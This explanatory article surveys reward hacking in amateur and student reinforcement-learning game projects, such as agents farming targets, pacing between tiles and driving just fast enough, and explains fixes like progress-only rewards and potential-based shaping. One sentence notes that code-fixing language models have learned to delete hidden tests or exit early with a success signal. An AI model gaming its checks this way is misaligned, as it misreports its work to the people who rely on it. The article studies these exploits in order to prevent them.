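# What hobbyist and student reinforcement learning projects reveal about reward hacking fixes

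## What is reward hacking, and how do amateurs train game agents?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, and after each action a piece of code called the reward function gives it a number. Training gradually changes the agent to increase the total of these numbers over the long run. Reward hacking happens when the agent earns a high total through behaviour that the designer did not intend and would reject. Researchers at large laboratories have met this problem many times, and so have hobbyists and students who train agents on racing games and old Game Boy games. Many of these amateurs have published both the exploit (the trick the agent found) and the patch (the change they made to stop it). Their records provide useful but uneven evidence about which patches work.

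### The training loop

Several amateur projects have trained agents to play Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player walks through towns and caves, catches creatures and uses them in battles. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical set-up. At every step the agent receives an observation, which consists of a shrunken grey copy of the screen, the two frames before it, a small map of the tiles the agent has already visited, and a few numbers such as the health of its creatures. The agent then chooses an action, which is one of seven buttons. The game runs for 24 frames, the reward function calculates the reward for that step, and the agent receives the next observation.

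The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In this project, it is a neural network with about two million adjustable numbers. An episode is one playthrough, from the starting point to a cut-off. Each episode is initially limited to 10,240 steps, and each story event that the agent completes adds 2,048 more. An untrained policy presses buttons more or less at random. After each batch of play, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make button presses that led to more reward more likely.

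"More reward" here means the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. The discount factor, a number just below 1, sets how much less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by it once more. Pleines and colleagues used 0.997 and paid 2 points for a story event, which gives:

- an event 333 steps away is worth 2 × 0.997³³³ ≈ 0.74 now;
- an event 3,000 steps away is worth 2 × 0.997³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002 now.

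The same reward function gave 0.005 for stepping on a new map tile, about twenty times the discounted reward for the distant event. As a rule of thumb, an agent gives little weight to rewards more than 1 ÷ (1 − discount factor) steps away, which is about 333 steps in this case. Pleines and colleagues saw this effect when they let the agent choose its first Pokémon. It consistently took Charmander, a poor choice against the first gym leader, because the other two were one and two button presses further away, which slightly delayed the reward for choosing. The fight in which the choice mattered was more than 3,000 steps away.

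Two training algorithms are common in amateur projects. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) plays a batch of steps with the current policy, then makes the actions that did better than expected more likely, while limiting how far one update can move the policy. Deep Q-learning trains a network to predict the return that would follow each available action, and mostly picks the action with the highest prediction. Google DeepMind (2026) recounts how a small team used deep Q-learning to train a network to play 49 Atari games from raw pixels.

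### Why builders add intermediate rewards

The real goal of a game is usually easy to state and detect, but an untrained agent almost never reaches it, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of the dungeon game NetHack. A player wins by carrying an amulet up from the bottom of the dungeon. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that rewarding them alone gives no usable signal. Builders therefore train on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper.

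Pokémon Red has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. When Pleines and colleagues removed the reward for new tiles, the agent visited about 35 map positions per episode instead of more than 4,000, and reached none of the milestones they tracked. Adding extra rewards like this is called reward shaping. It makes learning possible, but it also replaces what the designer wants with a proxy that the code can measure.

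Getting the proxy right is hard even for experts. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. The study then asked 30 experts to write a reward function for a tiny grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to stay fed for as many of 200 steps as possible, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy departed from the task. For example, a designer might reward drinking because it is a necessary step, but if being hungry and not thirsty earns as much reward as being fed, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for the whole episode. Booth and colleagues traced many of the mistakes to experts setting the reward for each situation by how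 good it looked. The algorithm adds up rewards over the episode, so a small reward that the agent can collect 200 times may exceed a large one that it collects once.

### The boat race

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They had included CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, in an internal benchmark of racing games. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress. Clark and Amodei used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with good racing.

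The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle, knocking over three targets each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players. Repeatedly collecting the same reward instead of making progress is called farming, and it is also the most common pattern in the amateur cases. The NetHack score rewarded farming too. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of descending.

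The boat's training algorithm worked correctly and increased the reward it was set to increase. Dharna and colleagues add that the reward function alone does not explain the result, since the same function would probably not have produced a boat that circled forever if the level had no lagoon or the targets were laid out a little differently. A designer has to consider the reward and the level together. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the targets as a shaping reward and note that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that it rewards only changes in a score attached to each state.

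Later writers have kept this idea and applied it more broadly. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward encourages the wrong behavior, and the designer has to rewrite it. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but the environment has a glitch or gap that the designer has to repair. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) applies much the same definition to language models that learn to fix software. Their reward comes from running hidden tests, and the known hacks include deleting the tests and ending the program early with a success signal.

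### Bugs, unexplored games and clever play

In amateur project logs, "the agent is cheating" can refer to quite different problems. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026), a university project on the opening of Pokémon Red, lists several as failures of its first agent. One was a true exploit, in which the agent paced between two tiles and collected a small movement reward each time. Another was a programming bug. In this game the first press of a direction button turns the character and only the second moves it, but the code treated one press as one step, so the agent spun on the spot. No change to the reward would have fixed this, and Mudireddy and Patibandla instead made every movement action press the button twice. In a third case, they had rewarded only rare events, and the policy failed to improve because the agent encountered those events too seldom.

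Comparing the return with performance on the real task usually separates these cases. A hacking agent has a high return but does badly at the task, while an agent that has not explored enough does badly on both measures. To diagnose poor exploration, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) suggests checks that an amateur can run in an afternoon: whether random play ever reaches a positive reward, whether a hand-written expert script can solve the task, and whether the reward lies beyond the horizon set by the discount factor. Bugs can produce almost any pattern, so Bista recommends testing the environment before tuning anything.

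A reward hack can also involve a bug. In a 2019 video by the YouTuber Code Bullet, a simulated figure that was meant to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because of an error in the physics. Krakovna and colleagues count this as specification gaming, their term for reward hacking. That seems right because, unlike the Pokémon trainer that earned nothing from spinning, this agent earned its reward through the bug.

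Clever play is harder to distinguish from reward hacking. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol that was so unconventional that some onlookers suspected an operator's mistake. The move helped to win the game and has since become part of Go knowledge. It was as unexpected as the circling boat. The difference is whether the designer accepts the behaviour on seeing it, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to draw the line. Pokémon Red has a borderline case. Trained agents often skip the second gym leader, Misty, and walk on to the next city, which the game allows. A speedrunner might approve, but Pleines and colleagues, who had counted beating Misty as a milestone, read it as a sign that critical events may need a stronger reward. Whether a behaviour is a hack therefore depends on what the designer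 intended, and a builder who never wrote that down can argue it either way afterwards.

### The amateur record

Here, a hobbyist is someone who trains agents in their own time without a laboratory's support, and a student is someone who does it for a class or a degree. Both have written self-driving programs for the racing game Trackmania. *Trackmania I*, from the hobbyist blog Hall of Dreams, counts eight people or groups who had published such programs by the start of 2024. Andreas Rottach, a German software developer, put code on GitHub in 2017, and Laurens Neinders wrote a bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente. A creator called Yosh has released videos since 2020, and another, PedroAI, streams the training live. The blog names three more who reported progress but published too little for anyone to judge it.

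The line between amateurs and academics is blurred. Peter Whidden, whose 2023 YouTube video of an agent playing Pokémon Red drew more than 7.5 million views, co-wrote the 2025 paper by Pleines and colleagues with academics. The form of a record matters more than whether its author is an amateur. A repository lets a reader inspect the reward function line by line, while a video shows the agent's behaviour but often leaves out the exact reward. Theses and preprints tend to give numbers, though these may come from very few runs.

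All of these records suffer from selection bias, because people are more likely to report a striking exploit, such as a burning boat, than a patch that had little effect. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers seldom document such episodes formally and mostly share them as anecdotes; 16 of the 26 in their own collection had never been written up before. Published cases can therefore show which exploits occur, but not how often they occur or how many patches failed without being reported.

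Amateurs also tend to change several things at once, which is sensible because they want a working agent. Mudireddy and Patibandla added penalties for pressing the same button repeatedly and, in the same round of changes, removed the Start and Select buttons. Movement rose from 27.2% to 68.2% of all actions. Either change might account for much of that rise. An ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest, would separate their effects. Mudireddy and Patibandla ran one for a different component, a record of visited tiles, but not for these two changes.

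Results also depend on luck, because each training run begins from a random seed that sets things like the network's starting values. Two runs with identical settings can end very differently. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the group averages differed by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.0016). This affects professional work too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) argues that small numbers of runs have created a false impression of fast progress. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that on one Atari benchmark, with five runs per game, a worthless change looks helpful in about half of all comparisons.

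Pleines and colleagues trained every version of their agent five times, at roughly 36 hours a run, though a version with memory took 24 days per run. Their standard agent beat Misty in 27% of episodes, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points between runs. Most hobbyists can't manage five runs, and someone with one desktop computer will usually train once and publish the result. One run is enough to prove that a reward function permits an exploit, because the exploit is visible on screen. But because results can vary this much between runs, a single better run after a patch is weak evidence that the patch caused the improvement.

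### Judging a patch

The return does not show whether a patch worked, because a patch often changes the reward function, and totals from before and after the change can't be compared. Evaluating a patch requires measuring both how often the exploit still occurs and how well the agent does at the real task, using a count that is not part of the reward function, such as races finished or gym leaders beaten. Many amateur records give only one of these measurements.

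Suppose a builder stops the targets in the boat race from reappearing, and the boat stops circling to hit them. The boat may begin to finish races, which means the fix has also improved performance on the task. It may instead drift about the harbour, no nearer the finish than before, perhaps because the agent was learning to steer only from the old reward. Or it may switch to another exploit, such as ramming a rival boat that happens to yield points. This last outcome, called displacement, is the easiest to miss, because the new exploit may take many more hours of training to appear than the builder spends watching after the old one has gone.

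## Do penalties and re-weighted rewards stop an exploit?

When an agent farms a reward, the builder's quickest response is to shrink that reward, enlarge another, or subtract points for the unwanted behaviour, and then retrain the agent. Editing the rewards takes minutes and requires little knowledge of the game's internals, which probably explains why it is the most common patch in amateur projects. It often removes the behaviour that prompted it, but fewer projects checked whether the agent then played any better.

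### A fighter that stood still, then ran

In February 2026 Shantanu Goel described training an agent on Kung Fu, an old fighting game in which the player walks along the floors of a building while enemies rush in. The first reward function combined the game's score with a separate count of kills. Because the agent could earn both without walking, it learned to stand still and kill enemies as they arrived, and it reached a score near 40,000.

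Goel then reduced the reward for score, removed the kill counter, and added a reward for movement and a penalty for time. The retrained agent no longer stood still, but just ran. It also lost its skill against knife throwers, who attack from a distance, and found safe spots in the game.

Running past enemies is mostly acceptable play, since the player is supposed to reach the end of each floor and a person in a hurry would also avoid fights that gain nothing. The agent's trouble with knife throwers isn't displacement either, because it got no reward for being hit. The old reward had trained the agent to fight. Once Goel cut the reward for fighting, the agent had less incentive to keep that skill, even though it still needed it to reach the end of the floor.

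The agent's use of safe spots comes closest to displacement. Sheltering briefly before moving on is how many people would play, but staying there to avoid losing would be a new exploit. The movement reward and the time penalty both discourage waiting, so brief sheltering is more likely. Because Goel made all four changes together, the result does not show which of them ended the farming. Removing the kill counter alone might have been enough, and might have harmed the agent's fighting less.

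### What changing a number can do

Re-weighting should work when it makes finishing the level worth more than repeating the exploit. Suppose an exploit gives 1 point every 10 steps and the agent can repeat it without end. With a discount factor of 0.99, those points are worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 10.5 points now. Suppose also that finishing the level takes 200 steps, gives one bonus and ends the episode. Discounting shrinks the bonus to about 13% of its size (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134), so it must exceed 78 points to be worth more than the exploit. If the builder halves the exploit's reward, the bonus has to exceed only 39 points.

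The best policy therefore changes abruptly at a threshold. With a finishing bonus of 30 points, halving the farmed reward still leaves farming the better choice, but cutting it to a third makes finishing better. A builder who tries one value and sees no effect may have stopped just short of the threshold. Even past the threshold, a larger bonus has no effect on an agent that has never finished the level.

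Other edits have less effect than they appear to. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. Neither does a fixed penalty per step if every episode lasts equally long, because every policy loses the same amount. This penalty matters only when the agent's behaviour affects when the episode ends. It then favours ending the episode quickly by any means, including dying, unless dying loses the agent more reward than it saves in step penalties.

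The remaining option is to penalise the exploit itself, which requires the builder to write code that recognises it. The agent then trains against that code.

### Driving just fast enough

The best amateur evidence on this point comes from a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. Zheng (2024), in *Exploring algorithmic approaches to best the game Hill Climb Racing*, built a version of a mobile game in which a car drives over steep hills and the run ends if the driver hits the ground. The score is the furthest distance reached, up to 1,000. Zheng compared reward functions that paid for three different things:

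- pressing the accelerator;
- getting further than before;
- having both wheels turn forwards.

Zheng tested each reward function with mild and harsh penalties. The mild version subtracted 0.1 for idling and 0.2 for reversing, and the harsh version subtracted five times as much. Crashing or getting stuck lost the agent 100 points in every version. Some agents chose between accelerating, reversing and idling, while others set the wheel speed directly. Zheng trained each combination five times for a million steps.

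Zheng then picked the best trained agents and ran each for 1,000 episodes:

| Reward paid for | Controls | Penalties | Mean score | Mean steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels turning forwards | Wheel speed | Harsh | 773 | 13,185 |
| Wheels turning forwards | Wheel speed | Mild | 765 | 13,316 |
| New distance | Three actions | Mild | 574 | 2,299 |
| New distance | Wheel speed | Mild | 528 | 4,833 |
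| Pressing the accelerator | Three actions | Mild | 396 | 1,349 |

The agents with the wheel reward went furthest but drove slowly. They covered about 0.06 units of distance per step, compared with 0.29 for the agent that earned its reward by pressing the accelerator. Zheng concluded that they had learned to drive just fast enough to avoid the rule that ends an episode when the car is stuck.

The reward function makes this a sensible policy. It gives 1 point for each step in which the wheels turn forwards, however slowly, and nothing for completing the course. Driving faster earns nothing extra, while driving slowly is probably safer and lets the car collect points for longer. The idling penalty was meant to keep the car moving, but it applies only to wheel speeds within 1 unit of zero, on a scale that runs to about 41. A car moving forwards just faster than that collects the full reward.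 Making the penalty five times larger shortened the average episode by only 1%, because the agents rarely incurred it.

The slow driving is a borderline case of reward hacking. The goal of the thesis was to maximise distance, and the slow agents drove the farthest. Zheng still treated the slow driving as a fault and suggested stricter time limits, which would change the rules of the game rather than the size of the penalty.

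Zheng also tried combining a bonus with a penalty, which rewarded the car for staying in the air and subtracted 0.5 for each step on the ground. This did not work in any of the three combinations tested. Agents with the new terms needed more steps of play to gain one unit of airtime (30 consecutive frames off the ground) than agents without them (79 against 75, 730 against 688, and 1,548 against 1,248). One likely reason is that a car in this game touches the ground most of the time whatever it does, so the penalty is nearly constant and gives the agent little indication of what to do differently.

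*Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Hyperparameters in the 3D Game Rocket League* (Critch, 2023), a thesis on a football game played with cars, compared whole reward functions, but with much less evidence. One agent was rewarded for the car's speed towards the ball and the ball's speed towards the goal. A second agent's reward depended instead on the distances from car to ball and from ball to goal. Both also got rewards for events such as goals. Each agent had a single training run of about 30 hours, at the same learning rate.

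Critch preferred the distance-based agent, mainly because its training loss was lower. But the loss, which the algorithm minimises when it updates the network, is a poor guide to skill. A car that barely moves may produce a very low loss because its rewards are easy to predict. Critch also judged, from watching the training, that the distance-based agent scored slightly more goals per hour.

In test matches, the two agents scored two goals early in the first session and none after that. Both often got stuck in one place, moving only slightly for up to an hour of game time. Parking beside the ball to collect a reward for being near it would be an exploit, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the speed-based agent got stuck too. Critch suspected that training had settled on a policy that no small change would improve. The thesis did not test a fix or record the return during the stuck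 periods, which would help to tell an exploit from a lack of training.

### Penalties for loops and repeated buttons

Mudireddy and Patibandla built the most elaborate penalties in these projects. They wrote separate code to detect their Pokémon Red agent's pacing and its repeated button presses.

The published reward table shows why pacing was attractive. Moving earns 0.2 points per tile, even when the agent steps back to where it has just been. Reaching tall grass, the goal of the second training stage, earns 20 points and ends the episode. At the project's discount factor of 0.999, uninterrupted pacing could be worth up to 200 points, so without penalties an agent could do much better by staying out of the grass.

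Mudireddy and Patibandla responded with three layers of loop detection:

- The first counts visits to each tile and subtracts a small amount after the third visit and more after the fifth.
- The second searches the last 20 actions for repeated patterns, such as alternating between two buttons.
- The third checks whether the agent keeps returning to within a small radius of an earlier position.

A separate rule subtracts 0.1 after the agent presses the same button three times in a row, and a further 0.2 after five. The agent also gets tiny bonuses for breaking out of a pattern and for using at least four different actions in a short period.

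One layer can catch an exploit that another misses. An agent that walks round a square of four tiles uses four different directions, so it earns the variety bonus and avoids the test for two-button patterns, but it soon incurs the visit penalty. A wide circuit is harder to catch, because the agent can pass over each tile three times before any visit penalty starts.

The main result is a fall in "loop episodes" from 41.2% to 4.7%, based on 1,000 episodes without the anti-loop system and 1,000 with it. Mudireddy and Patibandla count an episode as a loop episode if the agent visits one tile more than ten times or if the pattern detector fires more than twenty times. Both the visit count and the detector also trigger penalties, so training was reducing nearly the same quantity that the experiment measured. The fall shows that the penalties changed the behaviour they target, but an agent that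 replaced tight loops with wide, aimless circuits would produce the same fall.

The action counts have a similar limitation. Movement's share of all actions rose by 41 percentage points, while the A button and the "do nothing" action, which had made up 32.1% and 28.4% of choices, became much rarer. Part of this shift came from removing Start and Select, which open menus. At one point the agent had learned to go downstairs and save the game. B, Start and Select accounted for about 12% of the original actions, so the removal directly freed at most 12 of those 41 points. The indirect effect could be larger, since a character cannot walk while a menu is open. Unlike a penalty, removing the Start button makes it impossible for the agent to open the Start menu, however much reward it might get from doing so.

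Mudireddy and Patibandla also report that the entropy of the actions, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices, rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits, which they describe as an improvement of about 50% in exploration efficiency. The first figure does not fit their own action counts. If 32.1% of actions are A, 28.4% are "do nothing" and 27.2% are movement, the entropy must be at least 1.9 bits however the remaining actions divide, which is higher than the figure after the patch. The two sets of numbers may come from different samples, or one may contain an error, so the claimed rise is unreliable. Even a real rise would not show that the agent visited more new places, because the measure only covers how varied its button presses are.

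The finished agent left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60% and won the first battle in about 50%. Mudireddy and Patibandla give no success rates for agents trained without the penalties, so these numbers cannot show that the penalties helped with the game. They also say a person might have to intervene during text dialogues in testing.

Penalising repeated presses of A may have contributed to the agent's trouble with dialogue, because Pokémon Red players often press A several times in a row to move through text and choose attacks. Mudireddy and Patibandla do not connect the rule with the dialogue problem, and the agent may have struggled there for other reasons. A training run with the rule switched off whenever text is on the screen would help to settle the question.

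The same project also tried a different fix for repeated wandering, and tested it better. Mudireddy and Patibandla compared agents that saw only the game screen with agents that also received a map of the tiles they had visited. With the map, agents visited 48.1 different positions per episode instead of 34.2, and took 3.1 steps per new position instead of 4.8. Since the two versions differed in what the agent could see, part of the original wandering came from a lack of memory. An agent can't easily learn from a penalty for revisiting a tile if it can't tell that it has been there before.

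### Patches without a test

Other student and hobby projects describe the exploit but give little information about the fix. *Project 6*, a page from a personal portfolio, describes an agent that went to the edge of the playing area and stayed there. The builder corrected an error in how the code defined the boundaries and trained the agent again, but it still did this. The builder then added a penalty for staying at the wall, but also introduced new incentives, tuned the training settings and trained for longer. A later video shows an agent after 3,000 episodes of training. The wall penalty may have helped, or the agent may only have needed more training.

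In their student essay *Elaborate Operational Requirements to Address Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yaghoobzadehtari, Owusu Adomako and Paidar (2019) studied reward hacking by a simulated goalkeeper and striker. In the abstract, they credit more detailed requirements with stopping the two agents from gaming their results. The abstract gives no rate of hacking before or after the change, so it adds little evidence on whether such a patch works.

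One fighting-game agent found an exploit that would be awkward to fix by re-weighting, because no part of the reward function directly rewarded it. The agent came from the builders of the platform described in *DIAMBRA*, where people train agents on arcade-style games and enter them in tournaments. In a Reddit discussion, the project's account, DIAMBRA_AIArena, explained that the agent had found a sequence of moves that confused the game's scripted opponent and let the time run out, which led to a higher total reward in the long run.

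Another commenter asked whether standing still would work just as well. It would not. The builders tested their software with a do-nothing program, and the opponent chased and killed it. The agent's pacing was therefore a real skill against this opponent, although the builders agreed that running out the clock was a classic reward hack. They thought it could help game designers who want to find loopholes, and they reported no patch.

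A time penalty is the obvious fix, but it would also shrink the reward gap between a slow win and a quick defeat. Training against more varied opponents might work better, since the exploit depends on how one script responds. The discussion includes no test of either idea.

### Mild and harsh penalties

A builder whose small penalty fails will naturally try a larger one. Mudireddy and Patibandla started with large penalties for loops and repeated buttons, which made returns strongly negative and training unstable. Reducing the penalties roughly tenfold, to between 0.02 and 0.2 points in most cases, solved the problem. They give no training curves for the harsh version, but their explanation is plausible because an untrained agent presses buttons almost at random, so it often triggers penalties and seldom earns positive rewards. If each penalty is large, the losses far outweigh those few rewards,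 and the algorithm has little to learn from.

Zheng's five-run comparisons show that harshness alone does not predict the result. With a reward for pressing the accelerator, the harsh version did worse than random driving on a short course, while the mild version averaged almost 50, against about 15 for random driving. With a reward for new distance, the two versions did about equally well on that course. With the wheel reward and three-action controls, the harsh version did clearly better on the same course.

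The accelerator reward may have worked poorly because it took away a point every time the agent pressed reverse. Reversing also tilts the car forwards in the air, which a driver needs to do to land safely. The penalty therefore discouraged the use of a control that the task requires, as the rule against repeated A presses may have done in Pokémon. The distance reward did not penalize pressing reverse as long as the car was still gaining ground.

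Professional developers with far more resources have had the same problem. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how developers trained GT Sophy, an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. They wanted it to race hard without hitting other cars, so they first penalised it for every collision. The agent became timid, braking near opponents and giving way when they approached, partly because it lost points even when the other driver caused the crash. To show the effect more clearly, the developers trained another agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and drove on alone.

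This failure differs from the collapse in the Pokémon project. The racing agent had learned well and had found the best way to avoid a very large penalty. Suppose racing close to another car brings an expected gain of 1 point and carries a 5% risk of a collision. Racing close is then worthwhile only if the collision penalty is below 20 points. Above that, the best policy is to keep away, and increasing the penalty further only strengthens the reason to do so.

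Sony AI next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. The developers did not have enough labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand, based partly on conversations with race stewards. Every version of the rules had loopholes that let the agent hit opponents without losing points. About a week before a public race in July 2021, expert drivers tested the latest agents and warned that officials would disqualify them for pushing cars out of the way and blocking too aggressively.

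The version used in the race combined broad and narrow penalties. A small penalty for any contact removed the loopholes. A second penalty, for hitting a car from behind, grew with the square of the difference in speed. On one track, a third applied to collisions that were probably the agent's fault. In the race, the agents received two collision infractions and one warning, while the human drivers received one infraction. The developers had also changed other training settings and selected the best of a new batch of agents, so the result can't be attributed to the new penalties alone.

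The small penalty for any contact did not make the new agents timid, although a similar penalty had made earlier agents timid. Sony AI attributes this to better driving skill and better training opponents. The arithmetic above supports that explanation. If the risk of a collision falls from 5% to 1%, keeping away becomes the better choice only when the penalty exceeds 100 points.

The developers separately tested how the choice of opponents affected training, using three groups of opponents and training five agents from scratch against each. Agents that trained against a mixture of well-behaved opponents scored best and caused the fewest unsporting collisions. Those that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they later raced GT Sophy, because they had seen too little variety. Those that trained against aggressive opponents learned that any nearby car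 was likely to hit them, so they stayed away from other cars and were not very competitive.

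## Why does paying for progress only once prevent farming?

A penalty for an exploit works only as well as the code that detects the exploit. Mudireddy and Patibandla wrote three layers of loop detection for their Pokémon agent, but the agent could still avoid most penalties by moving in a wide enough circuit. Another approach is to set up the reward so that no loop of any shape gives a net gain, which means the builder doesn't need to detect loops.

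### What pacing is worth

Suppose an agent starts 10 tiles from a goal in a straight corridor. It gets 1 point for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. Reaching the goal earns it a bonus of 10 points and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99.

An agent that paces between two tiles earns a point on every other step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

An agent that walks straight to the goal earns about 9.6 for its ten steps and 9.1 for the discounted bonus, or 18.7 in total, far less than it would earn by pacing.

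Walking forward earns a reward on every step, so the best policy under this reward function is to walk to the last tile before the goal and pace there, rather than pace from the start. From that tile, finishing earns 1 + 10 = 11, while stepping back and then pacing earns 0.99 × 50.3, or about 49.7. Someone watching would see an agent that always seems about to succeed, and might conclude that it needs more training.

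With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus above about 49 would make finishing the better choice. With 0.999, the bonus would have to exceed about 499, and with no discounting, no bonus would be large enough. Builders often raise the discount factor to make an agent take account of distant rewards, but raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 also makes farming ten times as valuable.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

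This problem became well known through a case older than any of the amateur projects. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it headed away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

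A bicycle can't turn on the spot, so it rides in circles instead of pacing back and forth. On one half of each lap it gets closer to the goal and earns reward, and on the other half it gets further away without penalty. If the reward had been proportional to the distance gained, ten laps of a circle with a 50-metre radius would have earned as much as the whole journey. The agent also stayed upright throughout, so it had learned to balance, which looks like the harder half of the task.

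### Charging for steps back

The obvious fix is to subtract a point for each step away from the goal. Pacing in the corridor then earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, which adds up to about 0.5 after discounting. The total is slightly above zero because each loss comes one step after the matching gain and is discounted more.

In this corridor, the penalty for each tile moved away from the goal has to exceed about 0.77 before finishing becomes the better choice. With a penalty of 0.5, pacing beside the goal is still worth about 24.6 points, more than twice the 11 points for finishing. A penalty well above 1 causes a different problem in levels that require the player to go back before going forward. If a detour leads 20 tiles away from the goal, a penalty of 1 per tile subtracts 20 points, which the agent earns back on the return. With a penalty of 2, the agent loses 40 points and earns back only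 20, so it may learn to avoid detours altogether.

Builders can get the symmetry with little extra work by rewarding the change in position. *Initial Training in Mode 2 w Control2*, a training log for a racing agent, includes code that does this. The code numbers points along the track and sets the reward to the car's current number minus its last one, so a car that slips back to a lower number loses reward. It then subtracts another 0.05 in a branch labelled "going back". As written, that branch seems to run in every case except slow driving in the right direction, so a car going fast the right way would lose the 0.05 too. It's unclear from the log whether this did any harm, because the emulator crashed at around epoch 337, before it was clear what the agent was learning.

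### Paying only for a new record

A high-water mark is the furthest progress reached so far in an episode. If the code rewards the agent only for passing this mark, the agent isn't penalized for stepping back, but it gets no reward for crossing the same tile again. In the corridor, an agent that paces at the start gets 1 point for its first step and then no more. An agent can collect at most 10 points for movement, one for each tile, however long the episode lasts.

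The same idea works in two dimensions if the code rewards each tile only once. If Mudireddy and Patibandla had given their 0.2 points only for tiles the agent had not yet visited, pacing between two tiles would have earned 0.2 once, instead of up to 200 points. The reward would not have encouraged pacing, although the agent might still have paced if it had not learned what else to do.

Zheng's Hill Climb Racing results allow a fair comparison of the two styles of reward. With the same controls and the same mild penalties, the best agent rewarded for new distance drove about twice as fast as the best agent rewarded for turning its wheels. Rewarding progress only once removed the incentive to dawdle, because time on the road earned nothing. But the faster agent also covered less distance before its run ended, and the slower agent did better on the thesis's own measure.

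### Potential-based shaping

The third repair comes with a mathematical guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer begins with a potential, written Φ, which is a number attached to each state of the game. A state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

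F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that whatever potential the designer picks, any policy that is best with F added is also best without it, and the reverse.

In the corridor, a natural potential Φ is minus the number of tiles to the goal, so it is −10 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward gives a reward of 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and the step back gives 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.90. Standing still at the start gives 0.1 per step. This looks like a mistake because it rewards the agent for doing nothing.

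The table shows why it isn't one. It gives the values of two policies, both starting 10 tiles away, under each reward function so far.

| Reward for movement | Pacing at the start forever | Walking straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.1 |
| +1 forwards, nothing for a step back | 50.3 | 18.7 |
| +1 forwards, −1 for a step back | 0.5 | 18.7 |
| +1 for each new record | 1.0 | 18.7 |
| Potential-based | 10.0 | 19.1 |

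Potential-based shaping gives both policies exactly 10 extra points. An agent that stands still forever also gets 10, at 0.1 per step. Walking to the goal therefore stays ahead by 9.1, the discounted bonus, which is the same lead it had without shaping. Shaping does give the agent an earlier signal, because it gets most of the 10 points as soon as it moves forward instead of slowly while it waits.

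The reason is that the sum of the shaping rewards telescopes, meaning that each term cancels part of the next. Over an episode of T steps the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), and the same happens with every state along the way. Only the two ends survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state is fixed before the agent acts, so −Φ(s₀) can't favour one policy over another. If the game never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the other term, γᵀΦ(s_T), vanishes. The total discounted shaping reward therefore doesn't depend on the agent's route, and going round a loop adds nothing to it.

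Course slides by Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any closed loop should add up to zero, because otherwise an agent could repeat the loop to collect more reward. Rewards based on differences in potential always meet this condition, just as a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as far as they have descended.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides that share the paper's title, presents the short proof using Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. By the Bellman equation, this value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation for a game with F added to the reward. The values that satisfy this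 new equation are Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount. The ranking of the actions doesn't change, so the best policy stays the same.

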